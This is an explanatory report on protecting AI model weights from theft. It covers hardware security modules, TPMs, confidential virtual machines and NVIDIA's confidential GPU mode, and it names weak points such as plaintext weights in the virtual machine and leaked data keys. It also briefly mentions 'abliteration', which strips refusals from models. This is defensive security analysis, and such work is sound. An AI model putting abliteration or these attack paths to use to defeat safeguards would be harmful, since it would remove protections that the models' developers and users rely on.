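# Protecting AI model weights in hardware: security modules, trusted execution and confidential GPUs

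## Why protecting a model differs from protecting a key

An AI model's weights are the numbers a neural network acquires during training. When the model runs, which engineers call inference, the computer turns a user's text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, until the last layer produces the answer. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, devoted its report *Securing AI Model Weights* to these numbers because they combine the results of everything costly in developing an advanced model: the computing time, the training data and the engineers' improvements to the method. The weights also form a single digital object. Know-how is spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation can reveal some of it, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

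A model's weights take up a lot of storage. Their total size is the number of weights (or parameters, which means almost the same thing) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Makers of closed models rarely publish these figures, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The French company Mistral released one with 1 trillion parameters in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Two Chinese models, LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, have 1.6 trillion each, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits (half a byte) each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes, plus a little for the scaling factors stored with the 4-bit numbers.

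The calculations below all use one example model, which has 640 GB of weights spread over eight GPUs, 80 GB on each. A GPU, also called an accelerator, is a chip that carries out many multiplications at once. Each GPU needs somewhat more than 80 GB of memory, because it also has to hold the intermediate results of the calculation. The example is realistic, and modest by 2026 standards. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes A.X K2, a language model with 688 billion parameters, which would take up 688 GB at one byte per parameter.

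### Why a copy is enough

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Running a model costs far less than training it. In 2024 RAND compared a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 with an estimated half a cent or less of computing per thousand tokens (word fragments) at inference. Both prices are now out of date, but the large gap between training and inference costs remains.

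Open-weight models give a fair idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights, since anyone who downloads one is in the same position. A thief could remove the model's safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", which modifies a model so that it stops refusing requests, and reports that a search for the word on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 models. The developer would also lose oversight. Anthropic was able to find and ban accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development because Claude runs on systems the company oversees, but it would have no account to ban if someone ran a stolen copy on their own machines.

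A company cannot take back a stolen copy of its model's weights. If it loses a cryptographic key, it can issue a new one and limit the damage to whatever the old key protected. Replacing stolen weights would mean training a different model, and the thief would still have the old one. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

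RAND expected the large size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or block, but transfer times only partly support this. The example model takes about 14 hours to leave a building over a connection of 100 megabits per second, but under nine minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a speed that is ordinary in a data centre.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can restore it. The key is a short string of random bits, often 32 bytes long. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, distinguishes three states in which data may need this protection: at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use by a processor.

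Ordinary encryption protects weights well in storage and in transit. The owner of the example model can keep all 640 GB encrypted on disk and send them to a rented server over an encrypted connection. But to run the model, the server has to decrypt the weights and load them into the memory of the eight GPUs, where they stay readable for as long as the service is up, possibly for weeks. On a conventional cloud server, the operator can read its customers' memory without restriction, as ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025).

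A processor has to decrypt a model's weights because it does arithmetic with them. If a weight is 0.5 and the input is 4, the processor must produce 2. The encrypted form of 0.5 is an arbitrary pattern of bits, and multiplying that by 4 gives nonsense. Homomorphic encryption techniques are designed to avoid this problem by encrypting numbers so that calculations on the encrypted values decrypt to the right result. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, judged these techniques too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, so inference still requires full access to the decrypted weights.

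Operators keep the whole model loaded, even though many current models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", which are blocks of weights. Each token uses 16 of them, so only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for that token. But the selection changes from token to token, and a server handles many users at once, so their requests soon use nearly all the weights.

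### What a key can do that a model cannot

Keys have had good hardware protection for decades. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs operations with them without releasing them. A program sends the HSM data to decrypt or sign; the HSM checks that the program has permission, does the work internally and returns the result. An intruder who takes over the server can misuse the HSM for as long as the break-in lasts, but does not get the key. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small, cheap security chip in an ordinary computer that also stores keys and records which software the computer started. Both devices can hold only small secrets.

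The protection depends on how narrow the allowed requests are. Good key management services, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe them, never give out a key and allow only a short, fixed list of operations with it. An attacker then needs permission to use the key rather than knowledge of it, and permissions can change quickly.

Owners of large files apply this protection indirectly, through envelope encryption. They encrypt the bulk data with a short data key, and encrypt that data key with a master key stored in an HSM. To load the example model, the server sends the HSM the encrypted data key and gets back the 32-byte key that decrypts the 640 GB of weights. The HSM controls the release of the data key but cannot protect the decrypted weights in the server's memory, which are twenty billion times larger than the key.

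A model behind an interface is a little like a key in an HSM, because a chatbot's users send narrow requests and never see the weights. RAND recommends interfaces to the weights that resist copying. But much more has to fit behind a model's interface than behind a key's. Signing a message with a 32-byte key takes very little memory and a handful of operations that hardly change, so a manufacturer can seal everything inside one small device. Weights are part of the calculation itself, so they have to be where it happens. For the example model, that means eight of the most powerful chips available, the links between them, hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory and a large body of software that engineers keep revising.

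### Building a protected space around the calculation

Confidential computing is meant to enclose that whole apparatus. Its basic element is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor where the hardware shields code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator. Under the consortium's definition, a TEE must provide some assurance that outsiders cannot read or alter the data inside, or alter the code.

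Most TEEs are now confidential virtual machines, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026). A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, which lets several customers share one server under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that run an entire virtual machine inside a TEE. According to ANSSI, the processor reads data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to that virtual machine, computes on it, and encrypts the result before writing it back. The data is therefore unencrypted only inside the chip, and the hypervisor and the operator see ciphertext.

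That covers the main processor, but the example model's weights are in the GPUs. A confidential GPU is a GPU running in a mode that extends a confidential virtual machine's protection to it.

A model's owner, who may be on another continent, also needs to verify that the protected space exists before sending anything into it, and attestation makes this possible. The hardware produces a signed report that identifies the processor and its firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) and contains measurements of the software it has loaded. Each measurement is a hash, a short number computed from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. The owner checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, then compares the measurements with the expected values. In practice, a service called a key broker makes these checks automatically and, if they pass, releases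 the key that decrypts the weights. The consortium does not count a confidential virtual machine as confidential computing unless someone checks its attestation. It also concedes that measurements mainly describe the state at launch, so they do not show whether an attacker has exploited a flaw since then.

The model's owner relies on a root of trust, the component on which all later checks depend. It usually holds a key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. If that key leaks, an attacker can sign false reports that pass every later check. The owner also relies on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, this includes the operator's hypervisor and operating system. Confidential computing aims to remove those two from the trusted computing base, leaving the chips, their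 firmware and whatever runs inside the protected virtual machine. A bug in the inference software remains as dangerous as before, because that software handles the decrypted weights.

### Who distrusts whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to a typical deployment. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret from everyone else. The infrastructure operator, often a cloud company, runs the machines. The customer supplies the data that the model processes and wants to keep that data secret. NVIDIA's design guide *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that the operator also has reason to be suspicious, because the software it hosts may be malicious.

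The roles can overlap. A customer that installs a model in its own data centre is also the operator and has physical access to the machines. When a developer runs its own model on its own servers, only one organisation is involved, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that it may still want to keep the weights of models with dangerous capabilities out of reach of its own staff. In all of these arrangements, every party has to trust the chip manufacturer.

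The attackers differ mainly in what they can touch.

| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | What confidential computing aims to do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Software on the server, after breaking in over a network or from another customer's virtual machine | Keep the weights unreadable even if the hypervisor falls |
| Malicious administrator | The same software, with legitimate rights to start, change and stop workloads | The same; ANSSI calls this the core of the technology's promise |
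| Person with physical access | Memory modules, cables and the connections between chips | Partial protection at best |
| State | All of the above, and possibly the manufacturer or its suppliers | No protection if the manufacturer's keys or designs fall |

The sources behind the row on physical access disagree. In 2022 the consortium said that confidential computing should address basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connection between processor and memory, and excluded only long or invasive laboratory work. ANSSI wrote in 2025 that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they commit to resist. The consortium was more cautious in its 2026 paper, writing that the technology does not stop all physical attacks and relies partly on the data centre's physical security. The vendors' narrower commitment is what matters to someone deciding where to put a model.

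RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, cover attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states running top-priority operations. States vary widely in what they will spend. RAND also identified 38 ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Protecting the weights during inference blocks only some of these attacks, and an unencrypted backup would make the other protections pointless.

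### What counts as evidence

ANSSI noted in 2025 that none of the main confidential computing platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme in which independent laboratories test security products. Users therefore have to rely on the vendors' documents and on researchers who look for flaws.

Specifications define what a conforming device must do and how much it must be able to hold, and they are good evidence of what TPMs and HSMs were built for. Vendor documents are the best source on how a confidential GPU should work, though vendors seldom describe their mistakes. A protocol design can show that a key reaches only approved hardware, assuming the hardware reports its state accurately. Independent inspection tests such assumptions, but only as far as outsiders can examine a closed product.

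A single working attack proves that a protection fails under the conditions of the experiment, but the absence of published attacks may only mean that few people have tried. Performance measurements show whether a protection is fast enough for people to switch it on, but not whether it is secure. Product documentation shows where a buyer can get it. Expert assessments use all this evidence to judge how well a protection would work against particular attackers, but they are limited by the inspections and experiments available when the experts wrote them.

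## What TPM and HSM specifications show: hardware built for small secrets

Designers built HSMs and TPMs to protect short secrets, such as a PIN, a signing key or the key to an encrypted disk. Public specifications and data sheets list capacities from a few kilobytes to a few dozen megabytes.

### From cash machines to PC motherboards

Banks were the first large market for HSMs. When cash machines spread in the 1970s, a bank's central computer had to check customers' PINs, but the bank did not want its own programmers and operators reading them. So it put the cryptographic keys in a sealed box beside the computer, and the box did the few calculations that used them, such as checking a PIN or re-encrypting it for another bank. In 1999 Sean Smith and Steve Weingart of IBM described a more flexible device, a programmable secure coprocessor. It was a small general-purpose computer inside an enclosure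 that reacted to tampering, and customers could load their own software into it.

HSM makers still sell that option. Entrust's current product page, *nShield 5c HSM*, describes CodeSafe, an environment that runs a customer's own programs inside the device's protected boundary. This keeps secret data and the computation that uses it in the same protected place, which is what a model's owner wants on a larger scale. A very small neural network could probably run this way.

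The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, specified the TPM as a low-cost security chip that PC makers could add to every motherboard. PCs had been shipping with TPMs for more than a decade when *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) described the group's eight years of work on a more flexible and manageable version, which became TPM 2.0. The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* gives March 2026 as the date of its latest revision. The library defines many commands and algorithms. For PCs, a separate document called a profile specifies which of them a chip must support and how much it must be able to store.

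### How little a TPM has to hold

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (draft, December 2025) requires a PC's TPM to have 11,026 bytes of permanent storage for general data and another 6,896 bytes for keys and similar objects that survive a restart. The TPM's working memory must have room for three such objects at once. The draft requires permanent room for only two 3,072-bit RSA keys, which are large by these standards.

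An earlier version of the profile required even less, 3,834 bytes for general data, according to *Hardware requirements for the TwPM module* from Dasharo, an open-source firmware project. Much of the growth comes from cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, which needs much longer keys and signatures. The Trusted Computing Group's sample allocation includes 8,000 bytes for one post-quantum certificate.

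These figures are minimums that manufacturers may exceed, though they do not seem to do so by much. For example, the retailer Captech lists a TPM module for PC motherboards with 7,206 bytes of free storage. The new minimum is enough for 344 keys of 32 bytes each, but storing the example model would take 58 million TPMs.

### Sealing a key to a known state

A TPM can do a lot with a few bytes. In the operation known as sealing, it encrypts a key so that only the same chip can decrypt it, and only while the computer is in a chosen state. The chip records that state in at least 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only "extend" the register, and the TPM then joins the new measurement to the old contents and stores the hash of the two:

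new PCR value = hash(old PCR value, measurement)

During a measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it and extends a register with the result. If a server starts its firmware, then a boot loader, then an operating system, the register's final value depends on all three and on their order. If an intruder replaces the boot loader, the final value changes, and a key sealed to the original value stays encrypted. The intruder cannot restore the original value with further measurements, because that would require finding an input that makes the hash function produce a chosen output.

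An owner could seal the example model's data key to a server in this way, so that a thief who removed the disks would get only ciphertext. A remote party can also retrieve the measurements, as the chipmaker Infineon's page *OPTIGA™ TPM* describes, and attested key release builds on the same idea.

Sealing protects the key only until the TPM decrypts it and sends it to the main processor. If the TPM is a separate chip, the key crosses a bus on the motherboard. wolfSSL's *wolfTPM (TPM 2.0)*, a software library for programs that use these chips, can encrypt such values on the bus, but the programmer has to switch this on.

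### Keys that work without leaving

HSMs normally follow a stricter rule and do not release the key at all. Programs usually communicate with them through PKCS#11, an interface maintained by the standards body OASIS. Its *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 2.40* applies the same rule to smart cards. OASIS is still developing the interface, and *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* is a committee draft from April 2025.

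PKCS#11 enforces the rule through attributes attached to each key. In an older version of the standard, hosted by the software company Cryptsoft, a program can change `CKA_SENSITIVE` only to "true" and `CKA_EXTRACTABLE` only to "false", so neither change can be undone. If either attribute has that value, the device does not reveal the secret parts of a private key in plaintext. Another attribute, `CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE`, records whether the key has been locked from the start, which matters because someone might have copied it before an administrator locked it.

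A key marked sensitive cannot leave the device in plaintext, but if it is also extractable, it can leave wrapped, meaning encrypted under another key. Administrators use this for backups. If the wrapping key may also decrypt ordinary data, a program can have the device wrap the secret key, submit the result as an ordinary encrypted message, and get the secret key back in plaintext. The administrator has to prevent this by restricting what each wrapping key may do.

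None of these rules would help if someone could open the case and read the memory. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, covers that risk. NIST, the national standards agency, issued it in March 2019 to replace FIPS 140-2. The standard has four levels and, as NIST (2019) summarises it, covers the enclosure, software, user roles, self-tests and key handling.

*Physical Security*, a guide by the chipmaker AMD, explains the standard's physical requirements. When a device detects tampering, it should immediately erase all its unprotected keys. At Level 4, the detection must cover the entire enclosure. An attacker may also try to cause errors by running the device outside its normal operating range. Level 3 requires the manufacturer to either build in protection against this or put the device through testing, while Level 4 requires the protection.

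Erasure works well for keys. Overwriting a 32-byte key takes an instant and makes everything encrypted under it unreadable. The owner can restore the key later from a backup device. Thales' *Luna Network HSM 7*, a July 2026 data sheet for one of the main HSM product lines, lists backup HSMs for this purpose.

### Why the devices have stayed small

The Luna models have between 4 MB and 64 MB of memory. Thales does not explain the 64 MB limit, so the reasons for it have to be inferred from the specifications.

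Storage would probably be the easiest limit to lift if there were a market for HSMs with a terabyte of memory. Holding the example model would now take 10,000 of the largest Luna HSMs, which at 100 watts each could draw a megawatt. But 64 MB already holds two million 32-byte keys, so few customers are likely to have asked for more. When certificates outgrew the TPM profile's minimum storage, the minimum nearly tripled.

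Slow connections constrain TPMs. Many communicate over SPI, a simple bus that carries one bit per clock tick in each direction. The Trusted Computing Group requires support for 10 to 24 million ticks per second, which gives at most 3 MB per second. Data moves in pieces of 4 to 64 bytes, and each piece needs another 4 bytes for the command and address, so with the smallest pieces half the capacity goes to overhead.

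Measurements by wolfSSL show that a slow bus affects decryption much more than signing. An Infineon TPM on an SPI bus running at 43 MHz decrypted about 84 KB per second with AES-256, a standard cipher. A closely related Infineon chip on I2C, a slower bus running at 400 kHz, decrypted 3.9 KB per second. Signing fell only from 28 signatures per second to 14, because it moves very few bytes in or out of the chip. On the faster bus, the chip's own cryptography seems to be the bottleneck, since the bus could carry far more than 84 KB per second.

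HSMs have much faster connections than TPMs. The nShield 5s card plugs into a server through four lanes of PCIe 2.0 (Entrust, 2026). Those lanes can carry about 2 GB per second, so all 640 GB would pass through in under six minutes.

Certification suits small programs that rarely change. Dasharo estimates, based on experiments with a reference implementation, that the software for a TPM needs about 1 MB of flash storage and 128 KB of working memory, which is small enough for a laboratory to examine. NIST's guidance for buyers explains that the resulting validation applies only to a particular version, so a manufacturer that changes the code inside the boundary must return to the validation programme. That requirement works for a device that signs things the same way for ten years, but it would work badly for inference software that changes often.

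Heat is the hardest limit to overcome for AI. The nShield 5s measures about 17 by 7 centimetres and uses 25 watts, and a whole Luna appliance uses at most 100 watts. A single data-centre GPU draws several hundred watts or more, and the example model needs eight of them. A sealed enclosure traps that heat, but vents and coolant pipes create openings where an attacker can insert a probe. Surrounding a chip more completely with sensors also makes it harder to cool. RAND has nevertheless called for HSM-like devices for AI.

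### The example model, 4,096 bytes at a time

Cloud companies rent out access to keys in HSMs through key management services, which are also designed for small amounts of data. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, limits its Encrypt operation to 4,096 bytes per request with an ordinary symmetric key. With a 2,048-bit RSA key, the limit falls to 190 or 214 bytes, depending on the settings. AWS suggests using the operation for data such as a database password or a personal identifier.

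Passing the whole example model through such a service would take

640,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 4,096 bytes = 156,250,000 requests.

How long this takes depends on the device. The fastest Luna HSMs perform 17,000 operations per second with AES-GCM, a common method of encrypting data and detecting changes to it. At that rate it would take about two and a half hours, but this optimistically assumes that the rate holds for 4,096-byte requests. ChannelOnline's *SafeNet Luna Network Hardware Security Modules S700*, a reseller's listing for the slowest model in the same range, gives its figure as a rate for small packets. An older Entrust data sheet gives a bulk speed of 9,700 KB per second for its fastest model, encrypting with AES-256 in pieces of 1,024 bytes.

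AWS imposes its own default limit on symmetric operations, which *Request quotas* gives as 10,000 per second in many regions and 100,000 in a few large ones, such as Northern Virginia. The customer's other requests count towards the same limit.

| Route | Documented rate | Time for 640 GB |
|---|---|---|
| AWS key service, highest default quota (AWS) | 100,000 requests per second | 26 minutes |
| Fastest Luna HSM (Thales) | 17,000 operations per second | 2.6 hours, assuming 4,096 bytes per operation |
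| AWS key service, lowest default quota (AWS) | 10,000 requests per second | 4.3 hours |
| Fastest nShield Connect HSM (Entrust) | 9,700 KB per second | 18 hours |
| Infineon SLB9672 TPM on SPI (wolfSSL) | 84 KB per second | about 3 months |
| STMicro ST33KTPM2X TPM on SPI (wolfSSL) | 41 KB per second | about 6 months |
| Infineon SLB9673 TPM on I2C (wolfSSL) | 3.9 KB per second | about 5 years |

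A TPM is unworkable, but an HSM could be practical for some operators. An operator who restarts a model once a month could accept a delay of two and a half hours, or could buy ten HSMs to cut it to fifteen minutes.

The more serious objection is that decrypting the weights through the HSM would do little to protect them. Each request returns up to 4,096 bytes of decrypted weights to the server, and after 156 million requests the server has the entire model in its memory. A thief who can read that memory doesn't need the key, which is still safe inside the HSM. The server could discard each piece after using it, but it would then have to decrypt the weights again for the next token. This would take two and a half hours per token for a model that uses all its weights on every token.

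### One request instead of 156 million

Envelope encryption gets the same weights onto the same server with a single request. In the AWS version, the owner first calls GenerateDataKey, which, according to AWS, returns a new data key in plaintext and an encrypted copy of that key. The owner's computer encrypts the 640 GB with the plaintext key and then erases that key. An ordinary processor can do this encryption at gigabytes per second. The encrypted key can be stored next to the encrypted weights, because neither can be decrypted without the master key in the HSM.

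To load the model, the server sends that copy to the service for decryption, then uses the returned data key to decrypt the weights itself. Once the data key has left the HSM, the HSM cannot stop the server's software from copying it, writing it to a log file or sending it elsewhere. Disabling the master key blocks future decryption requests, but the server can still use the data key it already has.

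With envelope encryption, a thief who already has a copy of the encrypted weights needs only the 32-byte key, which fits in a single network packet. Such copies often exist in backups or at other sites, because people reasonably treat ciphertext as safe to move. The thief then doesn't have to move hundreds of gigabytes out of the building at the time of the theft, which is what RAND hoped would make theft easier to notice. Sending every piece of the weights through the HSM would at least have left 156 million requests in the logs, while a single request for a data key looks like any other restart.

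Owners can limit the damage a little by giving each GPU's 80 GB share its own data key, so that one leaked key exposes only an eighth of the example model. However, a server that loads all eight shares needs all eight keys. Owners could also re-encrypt the weights under a new data key after a suspected leak, but this doesn't protect encrypted copies that a thief has already taken.

The HSM's control over who gets the data key is still useful because it stops an intruder who finds the encrypted weights on a disk but has no permission to use the master key. But an intruder on the approved server can get the data key, because the HSM can't distinguish the intruder's request from a legitimate one.

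### What a certificate covers

NIST tells US federal agencies that data protected by cryptography without FIPS validation counts as unprotected plaintext. To validate a module, an accredited laboratory tests it and the government's validation programme checks the laboratory's work. A vendor that describes its product only as FIPS "compliant" is relying on its own assessment.

A buyer has to read the certificate closely to see what the laboratory tested. A security policy from Thales (2023), written for the earlier FIPS 140-2 standard, names the module as the Luna K7, a card that the company sells on its own and also builds into its network HSM. The validation therefore covers the card, not the network appliance around it, which has its own power supplies, ports and management software.

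According to NIST, a manufacturer may embed a validated module in another product without validating the whole product, and the module's validation does not assure that the product uses it correctly. An inference server could fetch its data key from a validated HSM and then save the decrypted weights to an unencrypted disk, and the HSM's certificate would remain valid. NIST moves certificates to a "historical" list after five years, or earlier if its rules change, and warns that their documentation may no longer describe how to use the module properly. A historical listing does not mean that anyone has found a flaw, but a "revoked" certificate is no longer valid.

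TPM specifications also leave open how the module is built. The Trusted Computing Group allows manufacturers to implement a TPM in hardware, firmware or software, and notes that its hardware requirements may not apply to firmware or software versions. Two servers can both list TPM 2.0 even though one has a separate security chip and the other runs the same functions in a protected part of its main processor. Both accept the same commands, but someone with physical access would have to attack them differently.

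NIST advises buyers to ask for a signed letter stating that a validated module provides all the cryptographic services in a product, and to check the module's certificate number and version against NIST's public list. For the example model, the letter could truthfully cover the HSM that holds the master key, but the eight GPUs, which hold the decrypted weights in memory, would be outside that module's boundary.

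## What vendor documents say: how a confidential GPU loads and holds weights

In July 2023, NVIDIA released a confidential mode as an early-access feature for the H100, which it describes as the first GPU to support confidential computing. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes how the mode works on the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, and on its successor, Blackwell. The paper gives enough detail to follow the example model from an encrypted disk to eight running GPUs.

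### Why the load starts in the main processor

A confidential GPU relies on a driver on the main processor to send it programs and data, including the model's weights, over PCIe, the standard connection for add-on hardware. If the driver ran in an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor could read the weights in the driver's memory before they reached the GPU, or copy the key that the driver uses to encrypt them. NVIDIA's design therefore depends on a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

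The operator's hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine containing the driver, the inference software and a program that will fetch the model's data key. From then on, the processor blocks anything outside the virtual machine from accessing the virtual machine's private memory. NVIDIA explains in its introduction to the H100 that this includes the GPU. The design therefore has to connect two protected spaces, the virtual machine and the GPU, across a part of the server that the operator controls.

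### Starting the GPU in a known state

The operator also switches on the GPU's confidential mode, which is designed to keep the operator out. The host software changes a persistent setting and resets the GPU. According to NVIDIA, the GPU's firmware then erases the memory and internal state, including the previous user's data, and sets up a hardware firewall. It opens the PCIe connection, which lets the host reach the GPU again, only after these steps are complete.

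The chip runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. The signature checks start from a root of trust in the chip, and the hardware then prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset. Signed firmware can still have bugs, and an attacker might try to install an old version with a known flaw, because its signature is still genuine. In the generations before Hopper, NVIDIA added a way to revoke old firmware.

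An operator could also leave the confidential mode off, or choose a third setting called CC-DevTools. This setting keeps the encryption but turns on the GPU's performance counters. The counters help programmers find bottlenecks, but they could also help an outsider infer what the GPU is doing. Software runs much the same under either setting, so the owner needs attestation to tell them apart.

In the full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, which should happen only after successful attestation. In CC-DevTools mode the bit is set from the start, which NVIDIA (2025) lists as a known issue in its release notes. An owner who skipped attestation could therefore load the example model into a GPU in this weaker mode and get no warning.

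### A shared key and a proof of identity

The driver and the GPU's firmware then set up an encrypted session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for identifying devices and exchanging keys. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them agree on a shared secret even if others can read their messages.

A toy version starts from two public numbers, 5 and 23. The driver picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The GPU picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

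driver: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2

GPU: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

Both sides now have the number 2, which neither sent over the connection. An eavesdropper who has 5, 23, 8 and 19 could easily find the secrets by trial and error, but real exchanges use numbers too large for this to be feasible.

Diffie-Hellman alone does not show who is at the other end. A malicious hypervisor could run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, and read everything that passes between them. To prevent this, the GPU must prove its identity with a key the hypervisor lacks. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100's fuses, which can be set only once. NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and uses it to issue a certificate for that chip. In Blackwell, according to a July 2026 NVIDIA post, the fused signing key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system.

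The next step is attestation, which checks the GPU's report using reference values and a list of revoked certificates that NVIDIA publishes. NVIDIA runs a remote service for this. Owners can also run the check locally on a network cut off from the internet, but their copy of the list may then be out of date.

In the July 2026 description, NVIDIA's service checks the GPU's report together with the main processor's measurements. Both are necessary because a genuine GPU gives no protection if the driver runs in an ordinary virtual machine. If the evidence passes, a key broker can send the virtual machine the 32-byte data key for the example model.

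### From disk to GPU memory

The weights then move in pieces, and each piece goes through the same steps:

1. The virtual machine reads encrypted weights from the disk. The hypervisor may handle this traffic, but has only ciphertext.
2. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the piece with the data key and writes the plaintext to the virtual machine's private memory.
3. The driver encrypts the piece again, this time with a session key that it shares with the GPU, and places it in a staging buffer. NVIDIA calls this a bounce buffer. It is ordinary shared memory that the operator can read.
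4. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data without occupying the main computing units, fetches the piece. It checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and writes it to the protected region of GPU memory.

The process repeats until each GPU has its 80 GB. NVIDIA measured a rate of roughly 4 GB per second for the H100. If that were the total rate for the whole model, loading all 640 GB would take a little under three minutes.

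At step 2, every weight is in plaintext inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who defeats the main processor's protection can steal the whole model without attacking a GPU. The attacker could also steal the data key and decrypt a copy of the file elsewhere. Keeping the weights secret therefore depends as much on the processor's TEE as on the GPU's.

Programs and commands sent to the GPU are also encrypted and signed. Otherwise, an operator could replace the program that processes the weights with one that copies them out.

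### How AES-GCM protects each piece

For traffic in and out of the GPU, NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. AES-GCM turns the key and a number called the initialization vector (IV) into a stream of random-looking bits, then combines that stream with the data using XOR, an operation that flips a bit of the data wherever the stream has a 1:

ciphertext = data XOR stream(key, IV)

The two sides must never use the same IV twice with one key. If they did, both pieces of data would be encrypted with the same keystream, and an eavesdropper could XOR the two ciphertexts to get the XOR of the data. An eavesdropper who already knew one piece, perhaps because it came from a public file, could then calculate the other.

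AES-GCM also produces a tag, a short value computed from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver computes its own tag and rejects the data if the two differ. Both sides also count messages and derive the IV from their own count, so that an attacker can't record a valid message and send it again. When the repeated message arrives, the receiver's count has increased and the check fails.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say there are 2⁹⁶ − 1 IVs available, or about 8 × 10²⁸, enough to last more than two trillion years at a billion messages per second. Yet NVIDIA's release notes warn that applications in Hopper's eight-GPU mode will crash when the IVs run out, and advise users to change keys often or restart the virtual machine. Both statements can be true only if most of the 96 bits are fixed and a much shorter part is used as a counter, which is a common way to build an IV. At least the failure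 is safe, because transfers stop instead of reusing an IV.

According to the same notes, keys cannot be replaced in Hopper's eight-GPU mode or, as of August 2025, on Blackwell. NVIDIA warns that a sophisticated attacker with high-level access could collect ciphertext over a long period and try to break the key. Loading the example model once puts about five billion 16-byte blocks through each GPU's encryption, which is a small amount for AES. The warning applies more to busy servers that run for months without a restart.

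### What keeps the weights inside

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs divide their memory into a protected and an unprotected region, and the weights go into the protected one. A firewall blocks the host from reading that region or reaching most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells that determine how the chip behaves. It also prevents GPU components that read protected memory from writing outside it unless hardware encrypts the data first. The copy engines do this encryption for ordinary transfers.

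Servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that has deep access to the server's hardware and lets technicians restart and repair it remotely. In confidential mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU gives this controller only basic information about the card's health. The mode also disables the performance counters and JTAG, a connection engineers use to debug chips.

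The firewall is meant to keep out the operator and the operator's other customers. It does not stop the software in the confidential virtual machine from using a copy engine to retrieve the weights and the driver to decrypt them.

### Removing the staging buffer

The staging buffer exists because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. In this design, the main processor does the second encryption in ordinary software. NVIDIA's operations guide recommends speeding this up with a newer version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

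Two newer standards would remove the buffer and the software encryption. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device into its protected space, so the device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware. In the loading sequence above, the driver would no longer re-encrypt the piece at step 3 or copy it into shared memory. The GPU would read the decrypted weights directly from private memory, and the link hardware would encrypt them in transit.

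The virtual machine would still decrypt the weights before the GPU fetched them, so the processor's TEE would remain essential. Direct access would also mean trusting the GPU more. Faulty GPU firmware can reach only what the driver puts in a staging buffer, but direct access might let it reach other parts of the virtual machine's memory, including the data key.

TDISP works only if the processor, GPU, firmware and driver all support it and any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU passes the encrypted traffic through. The white paper's list of operating modes presents TDISP as an existing alternative on Blackwell with compatible parts, but a later passage describes it as a future feature. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, August 2025, list only modes that use a bounce buffer.

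### From one GPU to a rack

Hopper's original confidential mode allows one GPU per virtual machine. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the example model cannot run in this mode.

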